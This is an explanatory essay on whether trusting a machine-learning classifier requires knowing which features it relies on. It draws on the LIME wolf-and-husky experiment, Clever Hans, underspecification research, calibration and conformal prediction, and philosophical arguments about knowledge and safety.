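# Does trusting a classifier require knowing which features it uses?

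## The wolf and husky classifier and the question it raises

A classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or an e-mail, to one of several classes. Mail services use classifiers to catch spam, banks use them to screen loan applications, and hospitals use them to pick out suspicious scans. To build a modern classifier, engineers supply examples labeled with the right answers, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers mostly match. Nobody writes down the rule it uses, and the result is often an opaque model, or black box, which is a program whose computation people cannot follow well enough to explain its outputs. Such a program can classify nearly every test example correctly and still rely on irrelevant features. Computer scientists and philosophers therefore disagree about when it deserves trust, and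 about whether trusting it requires knowing which features it uses.

A standard example in this debate is a small experiment with photographs of wolves and huskies. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, ran it to try out LIME, their method for explaining the outputs of any classifier. They chose 20 training photographs by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They passed each photograph through the first layers of Inception, a neural network that Google had already trained on images, and trained a logistic regression on the numbers that came out. Logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier, multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and converts the sum into a probability, here that the animal is a wolf. The weights are easy to read, but it is much harder to say what the numbers represent in the photograph. On 60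 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture, and "husky" otherwise, whatever the animal's colour, position or pose.

The subjects were 27 graduate students, all of whom had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Each student first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. Eight answers were correct. The two mistakes were a wolf without snow, which came out as a husky, and a husky in snow, which came out as a wolf. Ribeiro and colleagues asked each student whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then the students saw the same ten photographs again, this time with explanations, and answered the same questions. An explanation is an account of what an output depended on. In this experiment it was a copy of the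 photograph that kept only the patches that had counted most towards the answer. (LIME finds them by greying out patches and recording how the output changes.)

Before seeing the explanations, 10 of the 27 students trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a feature it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

These totals don't show how individual students changed their answers, but they do show that the students who mentioned snow were not exactly the ones who distrusted the classifier, even in an experiment built around one obvious feature. In the first round, 17 students distrusted the classifier and only 12 mentioned snow, so at least 5 distrusted it without mentioning snow, perhaps because it had made two mistakes in ten. In the second round, 3 students trusted it and only 2 failed to mention snow, so at least 1 mentioned snow and trusted it anyway.

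### What the experiment leaves open

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that twenty-seven students is a small sample, but the design is a bigger worry. Every student looked at the same photographs twice, first without explanations and then with them. On a second look at the two odd mistakes, a few more students might have noticed the snow without help. Students who are asked the same question again, alongside new material, can also guess that the experimenter hopes for a new answer. The study could have measured both effects with a comparison group that looked twice and never saw an explanation, but it didn't include one.

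In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), Colin, Fel and colleagues make the complaint about fixed order against a different study. They say the 2016 experiment lacked another control, a condition in which people see highlighted pictures that carry no information about the model. Without it, nobody can tell whether the content of the explanations or the mere presence of highlighting produced the results. Later experiments fixed some of these problems. Colin and colleagues reran the husky task with separate groups and both controls, and *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) included a no-explanation condition in a study of 200 users.

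The students also never saw a good classifier. This one deserved no trust, so every loss of trust counted as a success. If the explanations had simply made people suspicious of any program once they saw something of how it worked, the number who trusted this one would still have fallen from 10 to 3. To test whether explanations help people decide which classifiers to trust, rather than just making them less trusting, an experimenter has to include a classifier that works and see whether people still trust it.

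Snow was also an easy feature to find, because it occupies a definite part of the picture and LIME's explanations for images consist of parts of the picture. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labelled photographs "retro" because of a sepia tint, no selection of parts could express that, since the tint is everywhere.

### A planted flaw

In another common version of the story, somebody builds an animal classifier in earnest and later finds out that it detects snow. *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a notice from the University of California, Irvine (UCI) about a talk Singh gave that July, describes a classifier that one of his students made in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first". In the longer account by UCI Applied Innovation, Singh then shows his audience that the seemingly accurate program only recognised snow. A reader would naturally assume that the flaw was a surprise.

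"We trained this bad classifier intentionally", Ribeiro and colleagues write, to see whether the subjects could detect the flaw. The slides of a talk by Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016), also called *Why Should I Trust You?*, present the results under the question "Did ML experts notice it?" The Irvine account leaves out the intention, though it is compatible with the paper if the student was asked to build a flawed program and Singh saved the snow for the end of his story. A retelling from June 2017, a month before Singh's talk, also leaves it out and says the network "learned incorrectly". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes this retelling and corrects it from the original paper. The same essay traces a much older story, about an army program that was supposed to detect tanks but detected the weather or the time of day, and concludes that it probably never happened.

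Because the flaw was planted, the experiment shows that people can use an explanation to find a planted flaw, but it doesn't measure how often classifiers acquire such flaws when nobody plants them. The classifier also had not passed a serious test. Ribeiro and colleagues give no accuracy score for it, and they picked the ten photographs themselves, including the eight it classified correctly. Van Busschbach (2023) rebuilt a version of it for a bachelor's thesis, *Analysis on Local Model Explanations by LIME*, again with 20 training photographs. That version scored only 70% on ten test photographs that had the same bias built in.

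### A high score on the wrong test

The same paper contains a better example of a program that tests well for bad reasons. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. The messages came from 20 newsgroups, a collection of old posts to online discussion groups that researchers had long used to compare classifiers. The classifier trained on part of the collection and scored 94.0% on the rest. This score is its held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on examples that the engineers kept out of training but usually collected in the same way.

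LIME's explanations pointed to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from the technical headers of the messages and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier's output depends on, whether or not people have a name for it. The header words were shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the collected data but not reliably where someone might want to use the classifier. Snow was also a shortcut in the wolf photographs.

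To see how the shortcut affected accuracy on other text, Ribeiro and colleagues tested the classifier on 819 web pages from each class, which had no message headers. It scored 57.3%, where guessing would give about 50%. A difference like this between the data people test a model on and the data they later use it on is called a distribution shift. For the wolf classifier, photographs of huskies in snow would be one. Ribeiro and colleagues also tested a second newsgroup classifier, trained after someone had removed many of the misleading words by hand. It did worse on the held-out messages (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

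Nobody had planted this flaw. According to Ribeiro and colleagues, many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers for the same task that would not have worked elsewhere. The comparison also partly fixes a weakness in the husky experiment, because people now had a better and a worse classifier to compare. Ribeiro and colleagues recruited online workers with a basic knowledge of religion and no expertise in machine learning, and asked them which of the two would do better in the real world. Singh and colleagues report in their slides that 89% picked the right one with the help of explanations. Ranking two classifiers is still easier than deciding whether one is good enough to use, and the better one here, with an accuracy of 69.0%, might not be.

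Looking at the words the bad newsgroup classifier used was one way to expose it, and testing it on web pages was another. A person could have run that test, seen 57.3% accuracy and rejected the classifier without knowing about the word "Posting". But that person might not have had a reason to try web pages. It is much easier to think of testing a classifier on photographs of huskies in snow after wondering whether it relies on the snow.

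### Trusting a prediction and trusting a model

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between trusting a single prediction enough to act on it and trusting a model to behave reasonably once people use it.

Either can hold without the other. In a valley where it always snows, wolves are common and nobody keeps a husky, the snow program's answer "wolf" would be right nearly every time, and a resident who knew that the program relied on snow could sensibly act on that answer. An animal shelter in a northern town, where stray huskies arrive all winter, could not use the same program. Reliability is a program's tendency to give correct outputs in the circumstances where people use it, so the unchanged program is highly reliable in the valley and very unreliable at the shelter. Conversely, a model that is right 99 times in 100 may be reliable overall and still be a poor guide to an input unlike anything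 in its training data. A doctor with an unusual patient therefore has to consider whether the model is right about that patient, whatever its average accuracy.

An explanation of one output is most directly relevant to whether to trust that output. LIME describes how the classifier behaves on inputs close to a single photograph, and the features that matter there may not matter for another. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore say that one explained prediction is not enough to judge a whole model, and they add a procedure that selects a small, varied set of predictions for a person to inspect. In the husky experiment, the students had to judge the whole model from individual predictions. They saw ten explained predictions and answered a question about how the model would do in the real world.

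The students also reported the trust they felt, which is different from justified trust. Felt trust matters in practice to Ribeiro and colleagues because people will not use a model they do not trust. Justified trust is trust held for reasons that actually support it, and a questionnaire alone cannot measure it. We can say that the ten students who trusted the wolf classifier were mistaken only because the experimenters knew how they had built it. That knowledge also let the experimenters tell that the explanations were faithful, meaning that they correctly showed what the output depended on. Someone using an opaque model built by others lacks this knowledge, so they cannot use it to tell whether their trust is mistaken or whether the explanations are faithful.

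### Clever Hans

The problem is older than computers. In 1904 people crowded into a Berlin courtyard to watch a horse called Hans tap out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had taught him as one would teach a schoolchild. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away. That September, a commission of thirteen men looked for tricks and found none. Many people concluded that the horse could think, though the commission had not claimed this.

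Oskar Pfungst, who worked with the psychologist Carl Stumpf, ran controlled tests that October and November. He published the full investigation in German in 1907, and it was later translated into English as *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911). Pfungst showed the horse cards with numbers on them. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, and in 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst then fitted the horse with large blinders. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 trials in which he could see the questioner, and in two of the 35 in which he certainly could not. Pfungst then watched the questioners and found the cue. They bent forward slightly after asking, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the right number, they unknowingly jerked their heads up by a tiny amount, and he stopped. Pfungst reports that a person could get any answer from the horse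 by making these movements on purpose.

The head movement was a shortcut. It predicted the right answer whenever the questioner knew the answer, which was the case in nearly every performance. The performances also resembled held-out tests in that the questions were new each day, but almost nobody had thought to vary whether the questioner knew the answer.

Before Pfungst found the cue, the cards had already established that Hans could not read numbers. Changing the conditions and counting the errors was enough to withdraw trust in the horse's arithmetic. Finding the cue let Pfungst explain when Hans would succeed and when he would fail, which the error count could not do. For instance, it explained why Hans's answers got worse towards evening, as the light faded.

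### The thesis and its two readings

The wolf and horse cases suggest, but do not establish, a general rule that people should not trust a classifier until they know which features it uses. In both cases, learning the feature gave people a reason to withdraw trust, or a better understanding of why they should. It does not follow that not knowing the feature is a reason to withhold trust. That claim needs a further argument, and defenders and critics of the rule disagree about whether there is a good one.

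People who say that trusting a classifier requires knowing its features do not always mean the same thing. On a strict reading, justified trust always requires that knowledge, however good the other evidence is. On a conditional reading, people need it only when the other evidence does not cover the intended use, as when a hospital has tested the classifier on its own patients and wants to use it on another hospital's. In his blog post *LIME* (2016), Ribeiro asks for less than the strict reading does. He warns against making accuracy the sole ground for trust, because data can leak between training and testing and because the way people gather data can create correlations that do not exist in the world.

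The readings differ on whether people are justified in trusting a classifier that has stayed accurate through long testing on the kind of cases it will meet, but whose features nobody knows. For example, the northern shelter might have run such a program on every stray for five winters and had a vet check each answer. Under the strict reading, the staff who now rely on it are confident but not justified. Under the conditional reading, they are justified as long as the animals, the camera and the yard stay much the same, and finding out which features the program uses becomes urgent once one of those changes.

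## What an accuracy score can and cannot establish

Suppose the staff of the northern shelter compare the program's answers with the vet's and find that 800 of 1,000 were right. The 80% describes those 1,000 animals, but the staff care about the next one. To apply the figure to that animal, they have to assume that it comes from the same source as the others, as if the 1,000 had been drawn at random from all the animals, past and future. Under that assumption, held-out accuracy estimates the chance that the program will be right about a new case. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, describe such a test as a contract about a model's aggregate performance on future data from the same distribution.

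This reasoning doesn't depend on which features the classifier uses, so it applies to an opaque model as well as to a rule that anyone can read. It does require the test cases to be independent, since a hundred photographs of one stray provide little more evidence than one photograph. It also requires that nobody chose the program for its score on those cases, because the best of fifty programs on a single test usually owes part of its score to luck.

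### Sampling error

Even when all of this holds, a small test gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If a classifier gets 8 of 10 random cases right, the 95% confidence interval for its true accuracy runs from about 44% to 97%. (A 95% interval comes from a method whose intervals contain the true value in at least 95% of repeated samples.) With 800 right out of 1,000, the interval shrinks to about 77% to 82%. Its width is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases.

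The classifier in the husky experiment also got 8 of 10 photographs right, but Ribeiro and colleagues had picked the photographs by hand. The interval therefore only illustrates how little the students would have learned from ten random photographs.

### The snow rule in numbers

A larger sample reduces only this kind of error. To see what error remains, suppose a program uses only the snow rule from the husky experiment. Let p be the share of wolves that stand in snow and q the share of huskies that do. The program correctly classifies the wolves in snow, a share p of all wolves, and the huskies off snow, a share 1 − q of all huskies. With equal numbers of wolves and huskies, its accuracy is the average of these two shares, (p + 1 − q)/2.

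| Where the animals are | p | q | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training photographs | 1 | 0 | 100% |
| The ten photographs the students saw | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% |
| A place where every animal stands in snow | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| A place where most huskies but few wolves stand in snow | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% |

The program is the same in every row, and its accuracy depends only on the difference between p and q. Someone who collected 100,000 more photographs the way Ribeiro and colleagues collected the training set would measure 100% accuracy with almost no sampling error, but would learn nothing more about the place in the last row. A few exceptions in the data wouldn't help much. If one wolf in a hundred stood off snow and one husky in a hundred stood on it, the program would score 99%, and the missing 1% would look like ordinary error. Delzer and Bender (2026) write in *Reproducibility study on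 how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that validation and test data often contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so average accuracy overestimates how well a model will do elsewhere.

Real networks rarely rely on a single feature as the snow rule does, but they show the same pattern. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, usually waterbirds onto water and landbirds onto land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A standard network trained on Waterbirds reached an average accuracy of 97.3%, but only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average also depends on how the combinations are weighted. For standard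 training, *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports 98.1% when they are weighted by their share of the training set, 88.1% when they are weighted equally, and 70.7% on the worst one.

The husky experiment was harsher because its training photographs contained no exceptions. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, recreated that situation by removing every waterbird on land and every landbird on water from the training set. Accuracy on test pictures that included all four combinations of bird and background fell from 93.6% to 68.4%, and accuracy on the worst combination fell from 74.9% to 33.4%. A classifier that used only the background would have scored zero on that combination, so the network had learned something about birds, but not enough to be reliable.

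### Equal scores, different models

At least two rules fit the wolf and husky training photographs perfectly, one based on the snow and one based on the animals. Nothing in the photographs favours the animal rule, and both rules would score 100% on a held-out test of similar photographs.

Ribeiro and colleagues also simulated this problem with classifiers that sorted book and DVD reviews into positive and negative. They added ten artificial features to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of the examples of one class and 20% of the other, so it carried a little information about the answer. In the test data, it appeared in 10% of both classes and carried none. They then trained pairs of random forests, which are collections of simple decision trees that vote on the answer, until they had pairs whose validation accuracies were within 0.1% of each other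 but whose test accuracies differed by at least 5%. Nobody could have used the validation scores to tell which forest in such a pair was better.

Because Ribeiro and colleagues searched for pairs like this, the simulation shows that they exist but not how common they are. The validation sets were also small, with 320 reviews according to the paper's description. Each review therefore counted for about 0.3% of the accuracy score, and two classifiers "within 0.1%" of each other had the same number of correct answers. Sampling error probably contributed to both the ties and the gaps.

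D'Amour and colleagues studied the problem on a much larger scale and called it underspecification. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. The copies averaged 75.9% on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. The copies' ordinary scores were of little use in predicting which would do best on the pixelated pictures.

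The seed made little difference on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual settings. The same 50 copies averaged 25.9% accuracy there, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. Nearly all of the drop in accuracy was common to every copy, so retraining with another seed would not have avoided it.

In another experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT, a language model, to work out whom a pronoun refers to. All of them had an accuracy between 96.0% and 96.5%. The researchers then tested them on sentences in which grammar settled the answer but a stereotype about men's and women's jobs could interfere, and compared each version's tendency to link jobs with men or women to American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so versions with nearly the same accuracy relied on the stereotype to quite different degrees.

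Later work has found the same thing in newer systems and measured its practical effect. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech recogniser six times with different seeds. A speech recogniser transcribes speech instead of sorting it into classes, but the statistical problem is the same. On held-out audiobook recordings, the six error rates were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, another speech collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and the version that did best on audiobooks did worst. For the group of speakers that the recogniser served worst, the six versions spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single version, which accounts for chance in the choice of test recordings but not in training, was only 1.76 points wide. Using more training data, with more variety, made the differences between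 speaker groups depend less on the seed but did not remove the effect. In medical imaging, *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) uses simulations to show that claiming one model beats another requires more evidence once the seed is taken into account.

This is less of a worry for a shelter that tests the exact copy of the classifier it will use, on the kinds of animals it will see, until the supplier sends an update. The new copy may have the same score but make different mistakes, so the five winters of checked answers are weaker evidence about it than about the old one.

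In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks and measured ambiguity, the share of test cases on which at least two of the near-best networks in a pool disagreed. They also compared pairs of these networks that gave the same answer to the same input, using feature attribution, which scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The most important features often differed. Apicella and colleagues warn that this is not conclusive evidence of different mechanisms inside the networks, since attributions are only estimates.

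Such disagreement matters most to the person the decision is about. If one model refuses a loan and an equally accurate one would grant it, the applicant can fairly ask why the bank used the first. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) calls this a "crisis of justifiability", a term from earlier work.

### From the average to a single prediction

The snow rule's overall accuracy on the ten photographs was 80%, but that was not its accuracy on any of the four groups. It classified all the wolves in snow and huskies without snow correctly, and all the wolves without snow and huskies in snow incorrectly.

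Ordinary held-out accuracy measures performance on only one mixture of groups. One remedy is to report accuracy on the group where the classifier does worst, as Sagawa and colleagues do. Accuracy on any mixture is a weighted average of the group accuracies, so it cannot fall below the lowest one. A classifier that gets at least 90% in all four combinations of animal and ground would get at least 90% in the valley, at the shelter and anywhere else that differs only in how common the combinations are.

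This guarantee requires someone to name the right groups in advance, which for Waterbirds meant already suspecting that the background mattered. The mix of cases within each group must also stay the same. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), most methods lost worst-group accuracy when the mix of species within a minority group changed. The rare groups that matter most also have the fewest test cases. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) lists a Waterbirds validation set in which 13 of the 1,199 pictures show a waterbird on land. If a model got 8 of those 13 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group would run from about 32% to 86%.

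A worker using the classifier on an animal on bare ground can't tell whether the animal belongs to the group "wolves off snow", because that depends on whether it is a wolf. The worker can use the probability attached to the classifier's answer if the classifier is calibrated. In a calibrated classifier, about 80% of the answers given a probability of 80% are correct, and the same holds for other probabilities.

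The snow rule can be perfectly calibrated. In the ten photographs, four of the five animals in snow are wolves and four of the five off snow are huskies, so a program that used the rule and gave every answer 80% confidence would be right 80% of the time. In the place where p is 0.1 and q is 0.9, the same program would still give 80% confidence but be right one time in ten. Calibration therefore also depends on future cases resembling the cases used to check it. D'Amour and colleagues observed this with classifiers that detect eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two copies that differed only in their seed had nearly identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data, but markedly different calibration on a fifth.

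Conformal prediction turns any classifier's outputs into a set of possible answers with a stated chance of containing the right one. In a common version, the user takes labelled cases not used in training and scores each by how badly the classifier's output fits the true answer, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave to that answer. For 90% coverage, the user finds a threshold that about 90% of these scores do not exceed. The set for a new case includes every class whose score is at or below that threshold. *Conformal Inference for Experimental Attrition in Social Science Research* (2026) gives the general guarantee that the set contains the true answer with probability at least 1 − α, where α is the error rate the user accepts. The proof assumes that the old cases and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, but it assumes nothing about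 how the classifier works or how good it is.

Suppose the snow program, which reports 80% confidence in every answer, classifies many photographs with the same mix as the ten. If we require 90% coverage, the result is the set "wolf or husky" for every animal, which is always right but useless. If we require 75%, the result is a single answer each time. These answers are right 80% of the time, so the guarantee holds, even though the answer is wrong for every wolf off snow.

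The coverage is an average over all cases, but many applications need a prediction that is valid for a given individual, as Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) point out in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. Exact guarantees of that kind are impossible without assumptions about the distribution. According to *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), the method can be adapted to guarantee coverage within a large group, but the user must again choose the groups beforehand. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) shows that, for a weighted version, mild departures from exchangeability reduce coverage only slightly, though moving the snow program from the valley to the shelter would not be a mild departure.

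A classifier can also abstain and pass unfamiliar inputs to a person. This protects the user as long as the abstention method catches the inputs the classifier would get wrong. A husky in snow might slip through, because huskies and snow are both familiar and only the combination is new. Running several equally good copies and seeing where they disagree can help find doubtful cases. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, pairs of ResNet-50 copies disagreed on 51% of the ObjectNet pictures and on 25% of ordinary pictures from the same classes. This method fails where all the copies share a shortcut. Other detectors have to be trained, and distribution shift can degrade them too. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) tested small programs that use a language model's internal numbers to estimate which of its answers to reject. The programs scored 0.63 on the kind of data used to train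 them and 0.35 on a different kind of task.

### What knowing the feature adds

Someone who knows that the program relies on snow can forecast its accuracy at the shelter before anyone has labelled a photograph there, by putting a rough estimate of how often wolves and huskies stand in snow into the formula. They can also predict that a new breed or an unusual pose would not change the program's answers. An accuracy score from the valley, however precise, supports neither prediction.

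Knowing which feature a model uses can also help to repair it. Roder and Schweighofer suspected the background, so they cut out the birds automatically and pasted them onto other backgrounds for training. This raised overall accuracy from 68.4% to 95.1%, even though the training data contained no natural exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background. Mixing and recolouring the pictures, a general method not aimed at the background, lowered accuracy on the worst group from 33.4% to 15.9%.

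A forecast of how well a classifier will do on other text, based on the features it uses, can be wrong if the list of features is incomplete. Ribeiro and colleagues report that when the headers are removed from the newsgroup messages, the classifier instead uses the names of people who posted often, which are no more useful for classifying other text. Someone who knew only about the headers would have expected the classifier to do well on other text once they were removed.

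Wider testing can provide much of what knowing a classifier's features provides. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, in which a tester measures accuracy separately for subgroups, collects data under changed conditions, or alters an input and checks whether the output changes when it shouldn't. For example, a tester could paste the same husky onto grass and onto snow. If the answer changes with the background, the tester has found the feature without looking inside the program. Testing the program where it will be used requires even less knowledge of its features. The shelter could photograph 200 of its own animals and have the vet identify them. If the program got 20 right, the 95% interval for its accuracy would run from about 6% to 15%, and the staff could reject it without knowing that it relied on snow.

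Such a test needs cases from the place and time of use, and these are not always available in advance. Hospitals have had models that tested well fail at new sites. If the shelter's yard is bare for the first time in the sixth winter, the earlier record has no similar cases. Staff who know the program relies on snow can stop using it that morning. Otherwise, they can still discover the problem if the vet keeps checking the answers, but only after the program has made some mistakes.

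## Arguments that knowledge requires the right features

If the northern shelter's program has been right about nearly every stray for five winters, the staff have good evidence that it will be right about the next one. Some philosophers think this is not enough for trust, because the staff may have a true belief about the animal without knowing that it is true. Vandenburgh (2023) argues this in detail in *Machine Learning and Knowledge*. By trust he means treating a program's output as sufficient for belief, so a worker who trusts the program sees the answer "wolf" and believes it without checking further. His argument does not cover a worker who treats the answer as one clue among several.

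The argument has four premises:

1. A classifier deserves trust only if its users can properly believe its outputs and act on them without further inquiry.
2. People can properly believe something, and act on it, only if they know it.
3. To know something, a person has to be right for the right reason and not by luck.
4. A classifier that relies on a shortcut can be right nearly all the time without giving its users the right answer for the right reason.

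If all four premises are true, a very reliable classifier can still fail to deserve trust. Philosophers call the second premise the knowledge norm. Vandenburgh mostly borrows it from other writers and works out what follows for classifiers if we accept it.

### A stopped clock and a blue bus

Suppose a woman looks at a clock that reads 8:14 and correctly concludes that it is 8:14, unaware that the clock stopped long ago. She has a good reason for her belief, since clocks are usually right, but most philosophers would deny that she knows the time. They call examples like this Gettier cases, after Edmund Gettier, who argued in 1963 that a justified true belief is not always knowledge.

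Suppose the snow program correctly labels a wolf in snow "wolf". After five good winters, the worker is justified in believing the label, and the belief is true. But the program would have given the same label to a husky standing there, just as the clock would still have read 8:14 a minute later. Vandenburgh notes that reading clocks is a good method and the woman happened to read a stopped one, whereas a program that uses a shortcut has a method that itself depends on luck.

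He therefore suggests a second comparison, in which a bus causes a crash and the only evidence about who owns the bus is that the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the city's buses. A court that blamed the company in every such case would be right about 80% of the time. Yet the figure doesn't seem enough to hold the company liable, or even to stop looking for an eyewitness, because it has no direct connection to this crash.

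The numbers happen to match those in the husky experiment, where four of the five animals in snow were wolves. A user who knows this and gets the answer "wolf" from the snow program learns that the animal is in snow, where 80% of the animals are wolves. None of this evidence comes from the animal itself. The problem can be worse when one class is rare. If 2% of patients have a disease, a program that calls everyone healthy is right 98% of the time without using any information about the patients.

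The bus example may be persuasive partly because it is set in a courtroom. Holding a company liable involves blaming it, and someone who refuses to blame the Blue Bus company on this evidence might still be willing to bet at even odds that the bus was blue. If so, the example shows that blame requires more than a high probability, which is a weaker claim than saying that belief requires more.

### Beliefs that could easily have been false

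Vandenburgh makes "right by luck" more precise with the safety condition, which several philosophers require for knowledge. A belief is safe if it could not easily have been false, meaning that it is true in every similar situation in which the person would still hold it. For a belief based on a classifier, these are the similar situations in which the classifier gives the same answer. The belief based on the stopped clock is not safe, because at 8:15 the woman would have held the same belief and been wrong. At the northern shelter, a belief based on a correct "wolf" for a wolf in snow is also not safe, because the next animal through the gate could easily have been a husky that the classifier also labeled "wolf".

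The answer then depends on which situations count as nearby, and the number of changed pixels does not determine that. Vandenburgh points out that a patient who stands a few centimetres to one side produces an X-ray with very different pixels, although little in the world has changed. If a hacker planted an identical image in a healthy patient's record, no pixel would differ, but much else in the world would have to be different.

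His examples suggest two different answers. With animal pictures, he swaps the animal and keeps the background. A program that recognises gulls by the water behind them would also call a warbler over water a gull, so its correct answers about gulls are unsafe, even if gulls and water nearly always appear together. With changes of setting, he ties nearness to probability, so a detector that mistakes SARS for Covid gives safe diagnoses where SARS is very rare and unsafe ones where it is common.

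These answers conflict in the valley where it always snows and nobody keeps a husky. If we judge safety by imagining a husky in the wolf's place, a belief based on the snow program's "wolf" label is unsafe there too. If we judge it by probability, the belief is safe because a husky is so unlikely, and the resident can know that the animal is a wolf from a program that only detects snow.

Neither answer helps the argument much. If we can swap in any animal we can imagine, the argument also rules out ordinary knowledge. A zoo visitor can know she is looking at a zebra even though she could not tell it from a disguised mule. Vandenburgh agrees, because disguised mules are not a realistic possibility. If we go by probability instead, safety becomes very similar to reliability for a particular answer in a particular place. The shelter can measure that by testing the program on its own animals,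 without knowing which features it uses.

### Right features and known features

Even with probability as the measure, using the right features does not guarantee knowledge. In an example by the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a man drives through a district full of papier-mâché barn fronts and happens to look at one of the few real barns. He has a good reason to believe it is a barn, because it looks like one, but he does not know it is, because he could easily have been looking at a fake. Similarly, in a town full of dogs bred to look exactly like wolves, a program that examined only the animal would not let its users know that they had found a wolf, even when they had.

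A classifier can also be safe while using a feature it should ignore. Vandenburgh describes a program that reports whether x is 0 or 1. It receives x and an irrelevant number y, also 0 or 1, computes z = x + 0.3xy, and answers "1" if z is greater than 0.5. Since z is 0 when x is 0, and either 1 or 1.3 when x is 1, the program is always right even though y affects the calculation. When both numbers are 1, a faithful explanation could reasonably list y as a factor, but someone who rejected the program for using y would be rejecting a perfect classifier. Vandenburgh concludes that evidence of a wrong feature can be a warning sign without proving that the answers are unsafe.

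Safety doesn't require the user to know the features. Smart, James and colleagues (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, retell an example in which two bird-watchers, a novice and an expert, correctly take a bird for a pink-spotted flycatcher. The novice is guessing, but the expert's belief is justified even though she could not say exactly how she recognised the bird. A classifier might likewise use good features that nobody has identified. Grindrod, in *Computational Beliefs*, argues that beliefs based on machine-learning outputs can be safe, and also sensitive, which roughly means that the person would not hold the belief if it were false.

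Vandenburgh's argument therefore gives some support to the claim that a classifier should use the right features, but much less to the claim that people must know which ones it uses. Users still need some reason to think that the answers are safe. They could get one by learning that the classifier uses features of the animal, or by seeing it answer correctly when someone pastes the same husky onto grass and snow.

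### Acting without knowledge

The knowledge norm is also open to question. People often act sensibly on things they do not know. If a stray has a 30% chance of being a wolf, the staff should put it in the strong cage, even if nobody knows what it is. A defender of the norm can reply that the staff are acting on their knowledge that the chance is about 30%. This reply has some force, but the staff then need a well-founded probability, which they can get by checking the program's calibration on local animals.

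Vandenburgh supports his position by comparing classifiers to people: we should not trust somebody who tells the truth 90% of the time and deliberately makes things up the other 10%, even though 90% might sound respectable. But the dishonesty may explain much of our distrust. Many people would trust a weather forecaster who does her best and is right 90% of the time, at least when planning a picnic.

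### Learning that it is snow

Before the students in the husky experiment saw any explanations, some of them may have had a modest reason to trust the classifier, because it had labeled eight of ten photographs correctly. Learning that it relied on snow weakened that reason. Philosophers call information that takes away a justification a defeater. This one gives reason to doubt that the classifier's answer depends on the animal, without suggesting that any particular animal is a husky. Similarly, learning that a clock has stopped takes away the reason to believe its reading without suggesting some other time.

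Whether snow is a defeater depends on where the user is. It is a strong defeater for a user at the shelter, but not a defeater for a resident of the valley, who knows that no huskies live there.

It is less clear whether merely not knowing the feature has the same effect. One common view is that people should believe what their evidence supports. Vandenburgh accepts that, on this view, an accurate model's output can justify belief when nothing conflicts with it. Not knowing how a program works is not evidence that it works badly. If it were, the expert bird-watcher would lose her justification once she realized she couldn't explain how she identifies birds.

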